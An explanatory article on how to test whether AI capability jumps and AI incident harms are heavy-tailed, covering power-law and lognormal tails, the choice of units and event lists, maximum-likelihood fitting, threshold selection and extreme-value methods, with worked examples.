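# Testing whether AI capability jumps and AI incident harms are heavy-tailed

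## What a heavy tail is and which claims about AI depend on one

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. City populations, personal fortunes and the sizes of wars are common examples, while human height is a common counterexample. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, reports that the tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest (272 and 57 centimetres), while New York City had at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest American town. An average is therefore a much better summary of heights than of city populations. In the 2000 census, the mean population of an American city, town or village was 8,226. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, consider this figure useless for most purposes because so many people live in cities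 several orders of magnitude larger.

Several popular claims about artificial intelligence involve heavy tails. Some people expect AI capability to arrive in a few enormous steps. Others think that returns to computing power follow a power law, or that a few AI incidents will cause most of the harm. We can test these claims against data if we state them precisely enough, which takes a little mathematics.

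### The chance of exceeding a size

S(x) is the chance that an event is at least as large as x. It starts at 1 for the smallest events and falls towards zero as x grows. How fast it falls determines the shape of the tail.

In an exponential distribution with mean m, the probability of exceeding size x is S(x) = e^(−x/m), so each further unit of size cuts the probability by the same factor. The exponential is the usual borderline between light and heavy tails. Strictly, a tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(λx)·S(x) grows without limit for every positive λ. Some authors use the term only for distributions with infinite variance, which excludes the lognormal.

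A quantity has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. This tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. For a lognormal, S(x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, e^μ is the median and σ sets the spread. Newman thinks the abundance of North American bird species, which spans more than five orders of magnitude, probably follows this distribution. A lognormal's tail is heavy, but lighter than any power law's.

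In a power-law, or Pareto, distribution, the probability of exceeding a size x is S(x) = (x/x_min)^(−a) for sizes above a threshold x_min. Each tenfold increase in size divides that probability by 10^a, whatever the starting size, which is why physicists call such distributions scale-free.

Real quantities have limits. An epidemic, for example, cannot infect more people than exist. A truncated power law follows a power law up to some size, then either stops at a hard ceiling or falls off gradually through an extra exponential factor. Newman suggests the gradual version for forest fires. Neither version is heavy-tailed by the strict definition, because both eventually fall at least as fast as an exponential. Well below the limit, though, both are very hard to tell from a true power law.

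In each distribution in the table, 1 event in 100 reaches size 10. The table then compares the distributions at sizes 100 and 1,000. The exponential has a mean of 2.17, the lognormal has a median of 1 and σ of 0.99, and both power laws start at size 1 with a = 2.

| Distribution | Chance of reaching 10 | Chance of reaching 100 | Chance of reaching 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 10^200 |
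| Lognormal | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 610,000 | about 1 in 670 billion |
| Power law | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Power law with a ceiling at 500 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,400 | 0 |

The four distributions agree at size 10. At size 100, the power law and the exponential differ by a factor of 10^16, and at size 1,000 even the lognormal and the power law differ by a factor of several hundred thousand. Records that stop near size 10 therefore provide little direct evidence about which distribution is right at larger sizes.

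### Two exponents, and averages that do not exist

The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. Many papers instead report the density exponent α, and confusing the two can reverse a conclusion. The density p(x) is the probability per unit of size, and for a power law it is proportional to x^(−α). S(x) is the integral of the density from x upwards, which is proportional to x^(−(α−1)), so a = α − 1. Newman illustrates this with a million random numbers generated with a density exponent of 2.5. On logarithmic axes, their chance of exceeding a given size falls along a line of slope 1.5.

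A power law has a finite mean only if its tail exponent a is greater than 1. Suppose that sizes start at 1, and sort the events into bands from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100, and so on. Each band holds 10^(−a) times as many events as the band below it, but the events are ten times as large, so the band adds 10^(1−a) times as much to the average. With a = 2 that factor is one tenth, and the contributions soon become negligible. With a = 1 every band adds the same amount, and with a below 1 each band adds more than the one before, so in both cases the sum grows without limit.

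The mean is therefore infinite when a is 1 or less (α of 2 or less). Otherwise it equals a/(a − 1) times the threshold, which is twice the threshold at a = 2 and eleven times the threshold at a = 1.1. The variance depends on squared sizes, which grow a hundredfold from band to band, so it is infinite when a is 2 or less (α of 3 or less). Newman estimates exponents for twelve quantities, and eight of them fall in that range. For those eight, the error of an average does not shrink with the square root of the number of observations, as it usually does.

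Newman estimates a density exponent of 1.80 for 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths relative to population. The tail exponent is one less, 0.80, which implies an infinite mean. A reader who mistook 1.80 for the tail exponent would calculate a finite mean of 2.25 times the threshold where the tail begins.

Even when a distribution has an infinite mean, every finite sample has an average, but Newman explains that this average can vary enormously from one sample to the next. In practice some ceiling keeps the true mean finite, and the mean then depends mostly on where the ceiling lies. The blog post *Epidemics are 98% Below Average* calculates the mean number of infections per year in a world of ten billion people. The mean is 42 million, though only 1.25 percent of years reach it, and the 0.3 percent of years in which everybody catches the disease account for about 30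 million of it. Those frequencies imply a tail exponent of roughly 0.26. With that exponent, a population ten times as large would raise the mean about five and a half times without changing the frequency of smaller outbreaks. Nobody has ever recorded a year in which the whole world caught one disease, so most of this average comes from extrapolating far beyond the data.

### How one event can dominate a total

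The largest of n events from a power law grows roughly as n^(1/a). We can estimate its share of the total by giving the r-th largest event the size (n/r)^(1/a), which is about the size it would have under a power law with a threshold of 1. With a = 0.8 and 100 events, the largest has size 316 and all of them together come to about 1,050, so a single event supplies 30 percent of the total. With 10,000 events, the largest still supplies 24 percent. The same increase in the number of events reduces the largest event's share from 5 percent to 0.5 percent when a = 2, and from 5 percent to 0.1 percent for an exponential distribution. Real samples vary widely around these idealised figures.

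Newman also gives a formula for concentration. When a is above 1, the top fraction P of events accounts for a share P^((a−1)/a) of the total. At a = 1.1, roughly Newman's estimate for American wealth, the top 20 percent hold 86 percent of the total and the top 1 percent hold 66 percent. At a = 2, the top 1 percent hold only 10 percent. The top 1 percent of the lognormal in the table hold almost the same share, 9 percent, so finding that a few events make up much of the total is poor evidence for a power law in particular.

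Mathematicians call the general form of this effect the principle of a single big jump. When a sum of heavy-tailed quantities is large, "most likely one of the terms is responsible", according to the Mathematical Association of America's review of *An Introduction to Heavy Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*. With light tails, a large total usually comes from many terms that are all somewhat high. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) argues that the long debate over whether data follow a power law, a lognormal or a rival distribution matters less than it seems, because in all of them the maximum dominates the sum.

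That claim is too strong for prediction. The principle concerns unusually large totals. In an ordinary sample of 10,000 draws from the lognormal in the table, the largest draw supplies only about 0.2 percent of the total. The lognormal and the power law also give planners very different probabilities for an event of size 1,000.

### Power-law distributions and power-law curves

A power law can also relate one quantity to another with no chance involved. Newman gives the example of gravity, which weakens with the square of distance, and sets such laws aside because they are not statistical distributions. AI scaling laws are also of this kind. They are fitted curves that relate a model's error to computing power, data or model size. The simplest form is L = k·C^(−b), where L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text), C is the computing power used in training, and k and b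 are constants. The formula contains no probabilities and gives one value of L for each value of C.

People confuse power-law distributions with scaling laws because both make a straight line on logarithmic axes. For a distribution, the horizontal axis is the size of an event and the vertical axis is how often events reach that size. For a scaling law, the axes are an input and an output. In a scaling law with exponent b = 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 0.89. If computing power grows steadily, such a curve means smooth progress with no large steps, whereas a power-law distribution of steps would mean that a few steps are much larger than the rest.

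Before presenting a mathematical model of dangerous thresholds, *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) cites research in which test loss follows power-law trends. The next sentence mistakenly refers to "such step-changes", although a power-law curve has no steps.

Strongly diminishing returns can give outputs a much lighter tail than inputs. If x has tail exponent a, then x^b has tail exponent a/b. For example, if training budgets had a very heavy tail, with a = 1, and some measure of capability grew as the budget to the power 0.1, capability would have a tail exponent of 10, and extreme values would be very rare.

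### Three claims about AI

**Capability arrives in a few large jumps.** *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, attributes a version of this claim to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and disputes it. In that version, language models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding "in just a few years". Very fast growth over a few years can, however, consist entirely of small steps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* weighs several arguments for a sudden leap near artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. One is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI, though AI Impacts adds that this would not strictly be a discontinuity. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued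 for years over how lumpy AI progress is. The testable form of the claim is that the gains from one best model to the next have a tail heavy enough for a few gains to make up most of the total.

**Returns to computing power follow a power law.** *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports that a simple power law accurately describes how the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests changes with the training budget, as long as the ratio of training text to model size stays fixed. This claim is about a curve and does not require a heavy tail, so it can be true even if the claim about jumps is false.

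A bend in a curve of progress over time does not by itself confirm or refute a power law in computing power, because either more computing power or better methods could produce it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers adopt the loss as a common yardstick, and published some of the company's measurements. From these, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss, plotted by release date, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

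**A few incidents will account for most of the harm.** *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, warns that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling the worst risks. This is a conditional forecast, and the paper does not measure such a tail. One exact version of the claim is that the worst 1 percent of incidents cause more than half of all harm. By the formula for concentration, this requires a tail exponent below about 1.18 if harm follows a power law, or σ above about 2.3 if it follows a lognormal. The claim therefore depends on a very unequal distribution, but not necessarily a power law.

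The average past rate of capability gains is a fair guide to the next few years if the gains have a light tail, but if the tail is heavy, that average may leave out the jump that matters most. Similarly, a safety margin based on the worst incident so far may be too small if harms are heavy-tailed. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 1, half of all new records are at least double the old one, while under an exponential distribution with a hundred past events, only about one new record in a hundred is.

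## Choosing the quantity, the unit and the list of events

Estimating a tail exponent requires a list of events and a number for the size of each. For AI capability and many AI harms, analysts have to construct both, and their choices can create or remove a heavy tail before they fit a distribution.

### How a change of unit makes a power law

Suppose that each new best model beats the previous best by X points on some index, and that these record gains follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. The mean gain is then 1/λ, and the chance that a gain exceeds x is e^(−λx). Suppose also that each point multiplies the length of the tasks a model can complete by e^k, so that a gain of X points multiplies it by Y = e^(kX). Y exceeds y exactly when X exceeds (ln y)/k, which gives

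P(Y > y) = e^(−λ(ln y)/k) = y^(−λ/k).

This is a power law with tail exponent λ/k. The same models have light-tailed gains in points and heavy-tailed gains in task length. Newman gives the same derivation for word frequencies. Conversely, the logarithm of a power-law quantity is exponentially distributed, so taking logarithms removes the heavy tail.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If n records a year raise the index by a total of R points, the mean gain per record is R/n, so λ = n/R. If task length grows by a factor of g each year, k = (ln g)/R. The tail exponent is then λ/k = n/ln g, which doesn't depend on R.

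METR measures task length as a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's older estimate had the horizon growing about 3.3-fold a year, while more recent models imply about tenfold growth. With four records a year, the multipliers have a tail exponent of 3.4 at the older rate and 1.7 at the newer one. With two records a year and tenfold growth, the exponent is 0.87, so the mean multiplier is infinite. The gains in points are exponentially distributed in all three cases.

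Percentage scores have the opposite effect, because they have a ceiling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the highest legitimate score at about 93 percent, because around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. GPT-4.1's successor could therefore gain only about 3 points, however good it was.

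We therefore cannot say whether capability jumps are heavy-tailed until we choose a unit. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) points out that a power law produced by the choice of variable is often not an artefact, because that variable may be the natural one. If task length is what matters, its heavy tail matters too, but that tail is not evidence that models improve by unusual leaps.

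### Which unit to use

Index points have the advantage that successive gains add up to total progress. Multipliers compound instead, so a doubling followed by a tripling is a sixfold gain. An infinite mean multiplier therefore does not imply that one jump accounts for most of the progress.

Points on an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score, have a weakness because their spacing depends on a statistical model. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A one-unit gap between two models on MMLU corresponded to a gap on MMLU-Pro of 0.98 units in log-odds, 1.31 in percentages and 1.98 in logarithms. Six models are too few to settle which scale is best, but the comparison shows how much the choice of scale can change the measured size of a gain.

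Hours of work have a meaning outside any statistical model, and they can be added. But one event can dominate the total even when progress is perfectly regular. If task length grows tenfold a year in four steps that each multiply it by 1.78, the latest step always accounts for 44 percent of the total length reached. The tail exponent also depends on the task set. For seven models that METR measured with two versions of its tasks, Costa found that the horizon on the new version rose roughly as the horizon on the old version to the power 1.2. A tail exponent of 2 on the old version would therefore become about 1.7 on the new one.

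Equivalent computing power is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute, using the old methods, to match the new model. Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, combines its capability trend with data on training compute to separate the contribution of better software. This unit can be compared directly with budgets. However, if capability rises with the logarithm of compute, each index point multiplies equivalent computing power by a fixed factor, so exponentially distributed index gains again become a power law. Data are also scarce. Costa found no public compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed models in the sample, including all those released in 2026.

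Economic value is closest to what most people care about, and amounts of money can be added together. It is also the hardest quantity to measure because, as Costa notes, field results are difficult to attribute to one model. Value could jump without a jump in capability, for instance if a small gain made a model reliable enough to do a whole job.

The best units for testing whether a few jumps make up most of the progress are index points or the logarithm of task length, preferably both. A planner concerned with consequences should use the unit in which those consequences are measured, such as money or lives, even though the conversion adds error.

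### Dividing by a past rate

AI Impacts (2019) measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Within one series, dividing every jump by the same known rate leaves the tail exponent unchanged. But if analysts estimate a separate rate for each jump, dividing by rates close to zero can produce very large values and change the exponent.

Let J be the size of a jump and r the estimated rate, and assume that the two are independent and that the probability density of r at zero, f(0), is positive. J/r exceeds a large number y only when r lies between 0 and J/y. The chance of that is about f(0)·J/y. Averaged over all jumps, it becomes

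P(J/r > y) ≈ f(0)·(mean of J)/y.

The tail exponent is 1 for any jumps with a finite mean, whether they are exponential, normal or all identical.

Sornette, in *Mechanism for Powerlaws without Self-Organization*, uses this argument against a claim about hospital waiting lists. Researchers had found a power law in the relative changes in the lists' lengths and concluded that the lists regulated themselves. Sornette shows that dividing by a length that can approach zero gives a density exponent of exactly 2 (a tail exponent of 1), even if the lists change at random. Newman simulated fractional changes in the magnetisation of a magnet, which also fluctuates around zero, and obtained a density exponent of 1.98.

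A longer history reduces the problem. If all gains come from one exponential distribution and the rate is the average of n past gains, the chance that a new gain exceeds y times that average is exactly (1 + y/n)^(−n).

| Past gains used to estimate the rate | Tail exponent | Chance of 10 times the average | Chance of 100 times the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 101 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 243 | 1 in 4.1 million |
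| 20 | 20 | about 1 in 3,300 | about 1 in 4 × 10^15 |
| Rate known exactly | none (exponential) | about 1 in 22,000 | about 1 in 3 × 10^43 |

Even when the rate of progress is well measured, the number of months a capability gain represents depends on which period's rate is used. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) argues that Anthropic made as much progress in two months, with its model Claude Mythos Preview, as would normally take half a year. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has grown 90 percent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. A gain that takes six months at the later rate would therefore take more than eleven at the earlier one.

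### Ratings without numbers

Many incident databases grade severity in words such as minor, moderate and severe. These grades rank incidents but don't measure how many times larger one is than another, and a tail exponent depends on those ratios. The estimator that Clauset and colleagues recommend, for instance, uses the logarithm of the ratio of each size to the threshold.

Suppose that incidents are rated on three grades of severity, and that one in ten is at least moderate and one in a hundred is severe. If the grades stand for harms of 1, 10 and 100, the tail exponent is 1. If they stand for 1, 100 and 10,000, it is 0.5, and if they stand for 1, 2 and 3, the tail declines exponentially. The ratings fit all three scales equally well. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) accordingly treats the severity ratings in MIT's AI Incident Tracker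 as ordered groups.

Assigning weights to the grades does not solve the problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives each "Substantial" incident involving an autonomous vehicle a weight of 10. Only three incidents have that grade, and 96 percent are negligible or minor, so the top of the distribution consists of three incidents with a chosen weight. The paper recommends established injury scales, which would make the ratings more consistent but are also ordered grades.

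*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) rated the errors of 21 language models from 0 to 4 in half-point steps, and described the tail with a slope that seismologists use for earthquake magnitudes. A magnitude is the logarithm of a physical quantity, so if the number of earthquakes falls exponentially with magnitude, it follows a power law in that quantity. Error ratings can't be converted to an underlying quantity in this way. Wang concedes that a bounded scale cannot support claims about the far tail, and uses "heavy-tailed" to mean that the distribution declines more slowly than an exponential on this scale.

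Even the weaker result depends on how the levels are grouped and how the threshold is chosen. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the new ranking of models by slope had a correlation of only 0.16 with the old one. Larger models had heavier tails when the threshold was chosen by the main method, but lighter tails when it was fixed at 1.5.

Ratings are usable if their grades have numerical bounds. If one grade means 10 to 99 deaths and the next 100 to 999, the number of incidents in each band is enough to estimate the exponent without exact death tolls. Laws sometimes contain such bounds. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites California's SB 53, which uses thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Each threshold gives only one point on the curve S(x) for its own unit, and estimating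 a tail exponent requires at least two points in the same unit.

### What counts as one event

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) sorted 264,776 news reports into AI incidents. In early experiments they merged reports through chains of matches, so if A matched B and B matched C, all three became one incident. This produced an "incident" of more than 260,000 reports. They then required every report in a group to match every other, which gave 54,386 incidents, the largest with 151 reports. Their fitted density exponent of 2.53 (a tail exponent of 1.53) depends on this stricter rule, and it describes press coverage rather than harm. The rule also splits some incidents, producing 476 groups from a test set of 351 known incidents.

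Merging separate incidents by mistake usually makes the tail look heavier, while splitting one incident's harm among several entries makes it look lighter. Duplicate entries may each carry the incident's full harm, so the tail looks too heavy if famous incidents attract more duplicates than obscure ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which combines three databases, keeps records separate when in doubt because a wrong merge erases an incident, while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. This suits incident counts, but a study of the tail should check the largest incidents by hand.

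Some harms have no obvious boundaries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud. The scandal has no clear start or end, and an editor could record it as one incident or as one for each family. Gomez and colleagues report that the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. A day at that rate could count as one large event or about 160,000 small ones.

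The way harms are grouped and measured should depend on the purpose of the analysis. An insurer whose policy pays once per cause should group harms by cause, as the EU's rules on digital resilience require financial firms to do with related incidents. For a harm that continues at a low level across a large population, a monthly rate is more useful than an event size.

Analysts must also choose how to count capability gains. If a company releases two models in a month, an analyst can record two gains or one. The tail exponent for task length is n/ln g, where n is the number of records, so halving n halves the exponent.

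### How the list biases the tail

**Reporting and cut-offs.** Leaving out all events below a fixed size does not bias the fit if the fit starts above that size. But if the chance of a report rises gradually with size, as x^c, the observed tail exponent is a − c, where a is the true exponent. Suppose a = 1.5 and an incident a hundred times as large is ten times as likely to reach the press, so that c = 0.5. The observed exponent is then 1, which implies an infinite mean, while the true mean is three times the threshold.

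Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that news-based databases over-represent dramatic events and under-represent slow, diffuse harm. Over-representing dramatic events makes the tail look heavier, while under-representing diffuse harm could hide some of the largest totals and make it look lighter. Upper limits also make the tail look lighter, because a benchmark cannot measure a jump beyond its hardest tasks and a harm still in progress is listed at less than its final size.

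**Selection of striking cases.** AI Impacts drew on about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities and says that its cases are "heavily skewed" towards large ones. This collection can show that large jumps happen, but it overstates how common they are.

Mixing different kinds of event makes the tail heavier, even if each kind has a light tail. Suppose that 99 percent of incidents have exponentially distributed sizes with mean 1, and the other 1 percent have exponentially distributed sizes with mean 100. About 1 incident in 270 exceeds size 100. Under a single exponential distribution with the same overall mean, the chance would be below 1 in 10^21.

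Mengesha and colleagues found an extreme case when they searched the AI Incident Database for incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The assessed number of harms rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two composite entries, one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters. In a similar database run by the OECD, they found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed composites and duplicates. A tail fitted to the unfiltered entries would mostly reflect the difference in size between reports of individual cases and estimates for whole populations.

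If event sizes drift upward over time, a list that pools several years mixes small early events with large late ones, and its tail is heavier than that of any single year. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) includes steady exponential growth, observed at random times, among the known causes of power laws. The pooled list may also understate the size of a typical event next year.

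Whether there is drift can depend on the measure. Epoch AI found no acceleration in one of four capability metrics. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbot conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled from 2024 to 2025, while harmful responses grew by a factor of 1.7, so harmful responses per conversation fell even though their total rose. Dividing by a trend can remove drift if the trend stays well away from zero.

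Related events don't necessarily bias the estimated tail exponent, but treating them as independent makes the estimate look more precise than it is. With 100 independent events, the standard error is about 10 percent of the estimate. If the 100 events come from 25 causes, each producing four events of similar size, the standard error is about 20 percent. In Costa's audit, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from one METR programme, so an error in its tasks could affect most of the data.

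### Checklist before fitting

1. State the question and choose the unit in which the answer matters. Repeat the test in a second unit.
2. Look for estimated quantities in denominators, and check how close to zero they can come.
3. Give every severity grade numerical bounds, or do not estimate a tail exponent.
4. Write down the rule for merging events, then try a looser and a stricter one.
5. Find the size above which the list is nearly complete, and the largest size the measure can register.
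6. Record how each case entered the list, and separate individual cases from population estimates.
7. Compare early and late periods, and count independent causes and sources as well as events.

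## Fitting the tail and comparing it with rival shapes

Analysts mainly use two methods to study the tail of a list of event sizes. The procedure of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, common in physics and network science, fits a power law and compares it with other distributions. Extreme-value theory, common in insurance and hydrology, fits a more flexible curve to the largest events only. Both improve on the older method of drawing a straight line through points on a log-log plot, which goes back to Pareto's work on wealth in the 19th century.

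### Why a straight line is poor evidence

A power law makes a straight line on logarithmic axes, so many researchers have plotted a histogram, fitted a line by least squares and taken the exponent from its slope. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, tested this method on 50 samples of 10,000 random whole numbers from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5. The fitted lines gave an average exponent of 1.59. The tail exponent is one less than the density exponent, so this estimate implies a tail exponent of 0.59 instead of 1.5, and an infinite mean when the true mean is finite. Maximum likelihood, the method that Clauset and colleagues recommend, gave an average density exponent of 2.50.

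Fitting a straight line to a log-log histogram by least squares fails because the bins at the far end hold one event or none. Logarithms magnify the noise in those bins, and least squares gives them as much weight as bins with thousands of events. A plot of S(x), the share of events of size x or larger, is smoother. Clauset and colleagues fitted a line to such a plot and estimated a density exponent of 2.487, when the true value was 2.5. But the reported standard error was only 0.0003, which put the estimate more than 40 standard errors from the true value. The standard error was too small because the regression formula treats neighbouring points as independent, although they share most of their events.

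A line that fits well on logarithmic axes is also weak evidence that the distribution is a power law at all, though a clearly curved plot counts against one. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three samples looked roughly straight on these axes.

### The procedure of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

**Estimating the exponent.** Maximum likelihood selects the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For n events of sizes x₁ to xₙ, all at or above the threshold x_min, the probability density of each event is a·x_min^a / x^(a+1). Multiplying the n densities, taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives

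a = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min).

The estimated tail exponent, a, is 1 divided by the average logarithm of size relative to the threshold. Its standard error is about a/√n, where n is the number of events above the threshold. In small samples the estimate is too high on average, by a factor of n/(n − 1). Clauset and colleagues suggest having at least 50 events.

Whole numbers, such as counts of deaths, need a different formula. Replacing x_min in the sum with x_min − 0.5 gives an approximation that is accurate to about 1 percent if the threshold is 6 or more. The correction matters most at low thresholds. For whole numbers starting at 1 with a true density exponent of 2.5, the uncorrected formula gave an estimate of 4.46.

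**Choosing the threshold.** Few quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so the analyst has to decide where the tail begins. If the threshold is too low, the fit includes events that do not follow the power law. If it is too high, there are few events left and the estimate is noisy. The procedure tries each observed size as a threshold, estimates the exponent from the events at or above it, and calculates the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance,

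D = the largest gap between the observed and the fitted S(x).

The analyst chooses the threshold with the smallest D. In simulations, this worked well with about 1,000 or more events in the tail. To measure the uncertainty, the analyst repeats the whole calculation on perhaps a thousand new lists, each drawn at random with replacement from the original data. For 9,101 terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2006, Clauset and colleagues put the threshold at 12 deaths, which left 547 attacks in the tail, with an uncertainty of 1,663 attacks.

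The rule also has a weakness with whole numbers. Tiandong Wang's *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (2026) shows that, for the number of links per node in networks, the rule can leave a bias about as large as the sampling error. In one network, the estimated tail exponent was 6.05 when the search covered all thresholds and 3.02 when it covered a narrower range. In 9.9 percent of 3,440 lists, changing how many tied values were kept at the threshold could change the verdict on whether the variance was finite. A careful analyst therefore publishes the exponent for a range of thresholds, not only for the one the rule selects.

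**Testing the fit.** Maximum likelihood returns an exponent even for data that don't follow a power law, so the analyst checks the fit by generating many artificial datasets. Each artificial event comes from the fitted power law with probability n_tail/n, where n_tail is the number of real events in the tail and n is the total number. Otherwise it is a random draw from the real events below the threshold. The analyst then fits each artificial dataset from scratch, including its threshold, and calculates its D. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that fit worse than the real one.

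Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. This cut-off is stricter than the usual 0.05 because a low p-value here counts against the hypothesis of interest. At this cut-off, the test wrongly rejects about one true power law in ten. About 2,500 artificial datasets give a p-value accurate to 0.01.

**Comparing rival distributions.** A high p-value shows only that a power law is plausible, and another distribution may fit as well or better. The last step is to fit the exponential, the lognormal and the truncated power law to the same events above the same threshold. For each rival, the analyst calculates the log-likelihood ratio

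R = Σ [ln p₁(xᵢ) − ln p₂(xᵢ)],

where p₁ is the density under the power law and p₂ the density under the rival. A positive R favours the power law and a negative one the rival. The sign may be due to chance, however, so the analyst also needs the standard deviation σ of the n individual differences. If neither distribution were really better, R/(σ√n) would roughly follow a standard normal distribution, which gives a second p-value. If this is 0.1 or more, the data favour neither distribution.

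A small p-value in this comparison means that the sign of R is trustworthy, whereas in the test of fit it is evidence against the power law. In simulations, Clauset and colleagues often mistook lognormals for power laws, or the reverse, when they relied on the sign alone. Also requiring a small p-value reduced the error rate to a few per thousand.

The truncated power law (here, a power law multiplied by an exponential factor) needs a separate test because it includes the pure power law as a special case and so always fits at least as well. The analyst compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A gain above about 1.35, before doubling, gives a p-value below 0.1.

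Clauset and colleagues applied these methods to 24 datasets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the test of fit. After the comparisons, they judged support for a pure power law good in one case (the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*), moderate in ten and absent in three. In the remaining ten, the truncated power law fitted better. The comparisons matter even for data that pass the test of fit. Solar flares had the best possible p-value, 1.00, but the truncated power law fitted them clearly better.

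### Ten losses worked by hand

Suppose an insurer has recorded ten losses of 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 2.6, 3.5, 5, 9, 20 and 100 million dollars. It records only losses of at least 1 million dollars, so the threshold is fixed at that value.

The natural logarithms of the losses are 0, 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 0.96, 1.25, 1.61, 2.20, 3.00 and 4.61. They add up to 14.9, so the tail exponent is 10/14.9 = 0.67, with a standard error of 0.67/√10 = 0.21. The range within two standard errors is 0.25 to 1.10. The logarithms of a power law are exponentially distributed, so we can also calculate an exact 95 percent interval, which is 0.32 to 1.15. The mean loss could therefore be finite or infinite. Correcting for small-sample bias lowers the estimate of the exponent to 0.60.

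The estimated exponent depends strongly on the largest loss. Without that loss, the estimate is 9/10.3 = 0.87, though dropping an inconvenient loss is not a legitimate way to estimate the exponent.

The power law easily passes the goodness-of-fit test, since the largest gap between the observed and fitted S(x) is 0.10. Goldstein and colleagues calculate that one in ten samples of ten observations from a discrete power law has a gap above 0.18, and the corresponding figure is higher for continuous data like these.

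The best-fitting exponential distribution above the threshold has a mean excess of 13.6. The ten losses are about 1,300 times as probable under the power law as under this exponential (R = 7.2). The p-value is 0.05, which is enough to prefer the power law, although the normal approximation is rough with ten events. Without the loss of 100, the p-value is 0.58, so almost all the evidence for a heavy tail comes from that one loss.

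The comparison with the lognormal has no winner. The best-fitting lognormal makes the ten losses about 4 percent more probable than the power law does, which is negligible. The two distributions nevertheless have very different consequences:

| | Power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss ($ million) | infinite | about 51 |
| Chance that a loss reaches 1,000 | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 210 |
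| Chance that a loss reaches 1 million | about 1 in 11,000 | about 1 in 550,000 |

The average of the ten recorded losses is 14.6, well below either mean.

### Extreme-value methods

Extreme-value theory starts from a theorem about what lies above a high threshold. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, who apply it to losses from cybercrime, explain that the amounts by which events exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The theorem covers nearly all the distributions in common use. If y is the excess over the threshold, the chance of a larger excess is

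S(y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ is the shape parameter. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with tail exponent a = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/β). If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than −β/ξ. The mean is finite if ξ is below 1, and the variance if ξ is below 0.5.

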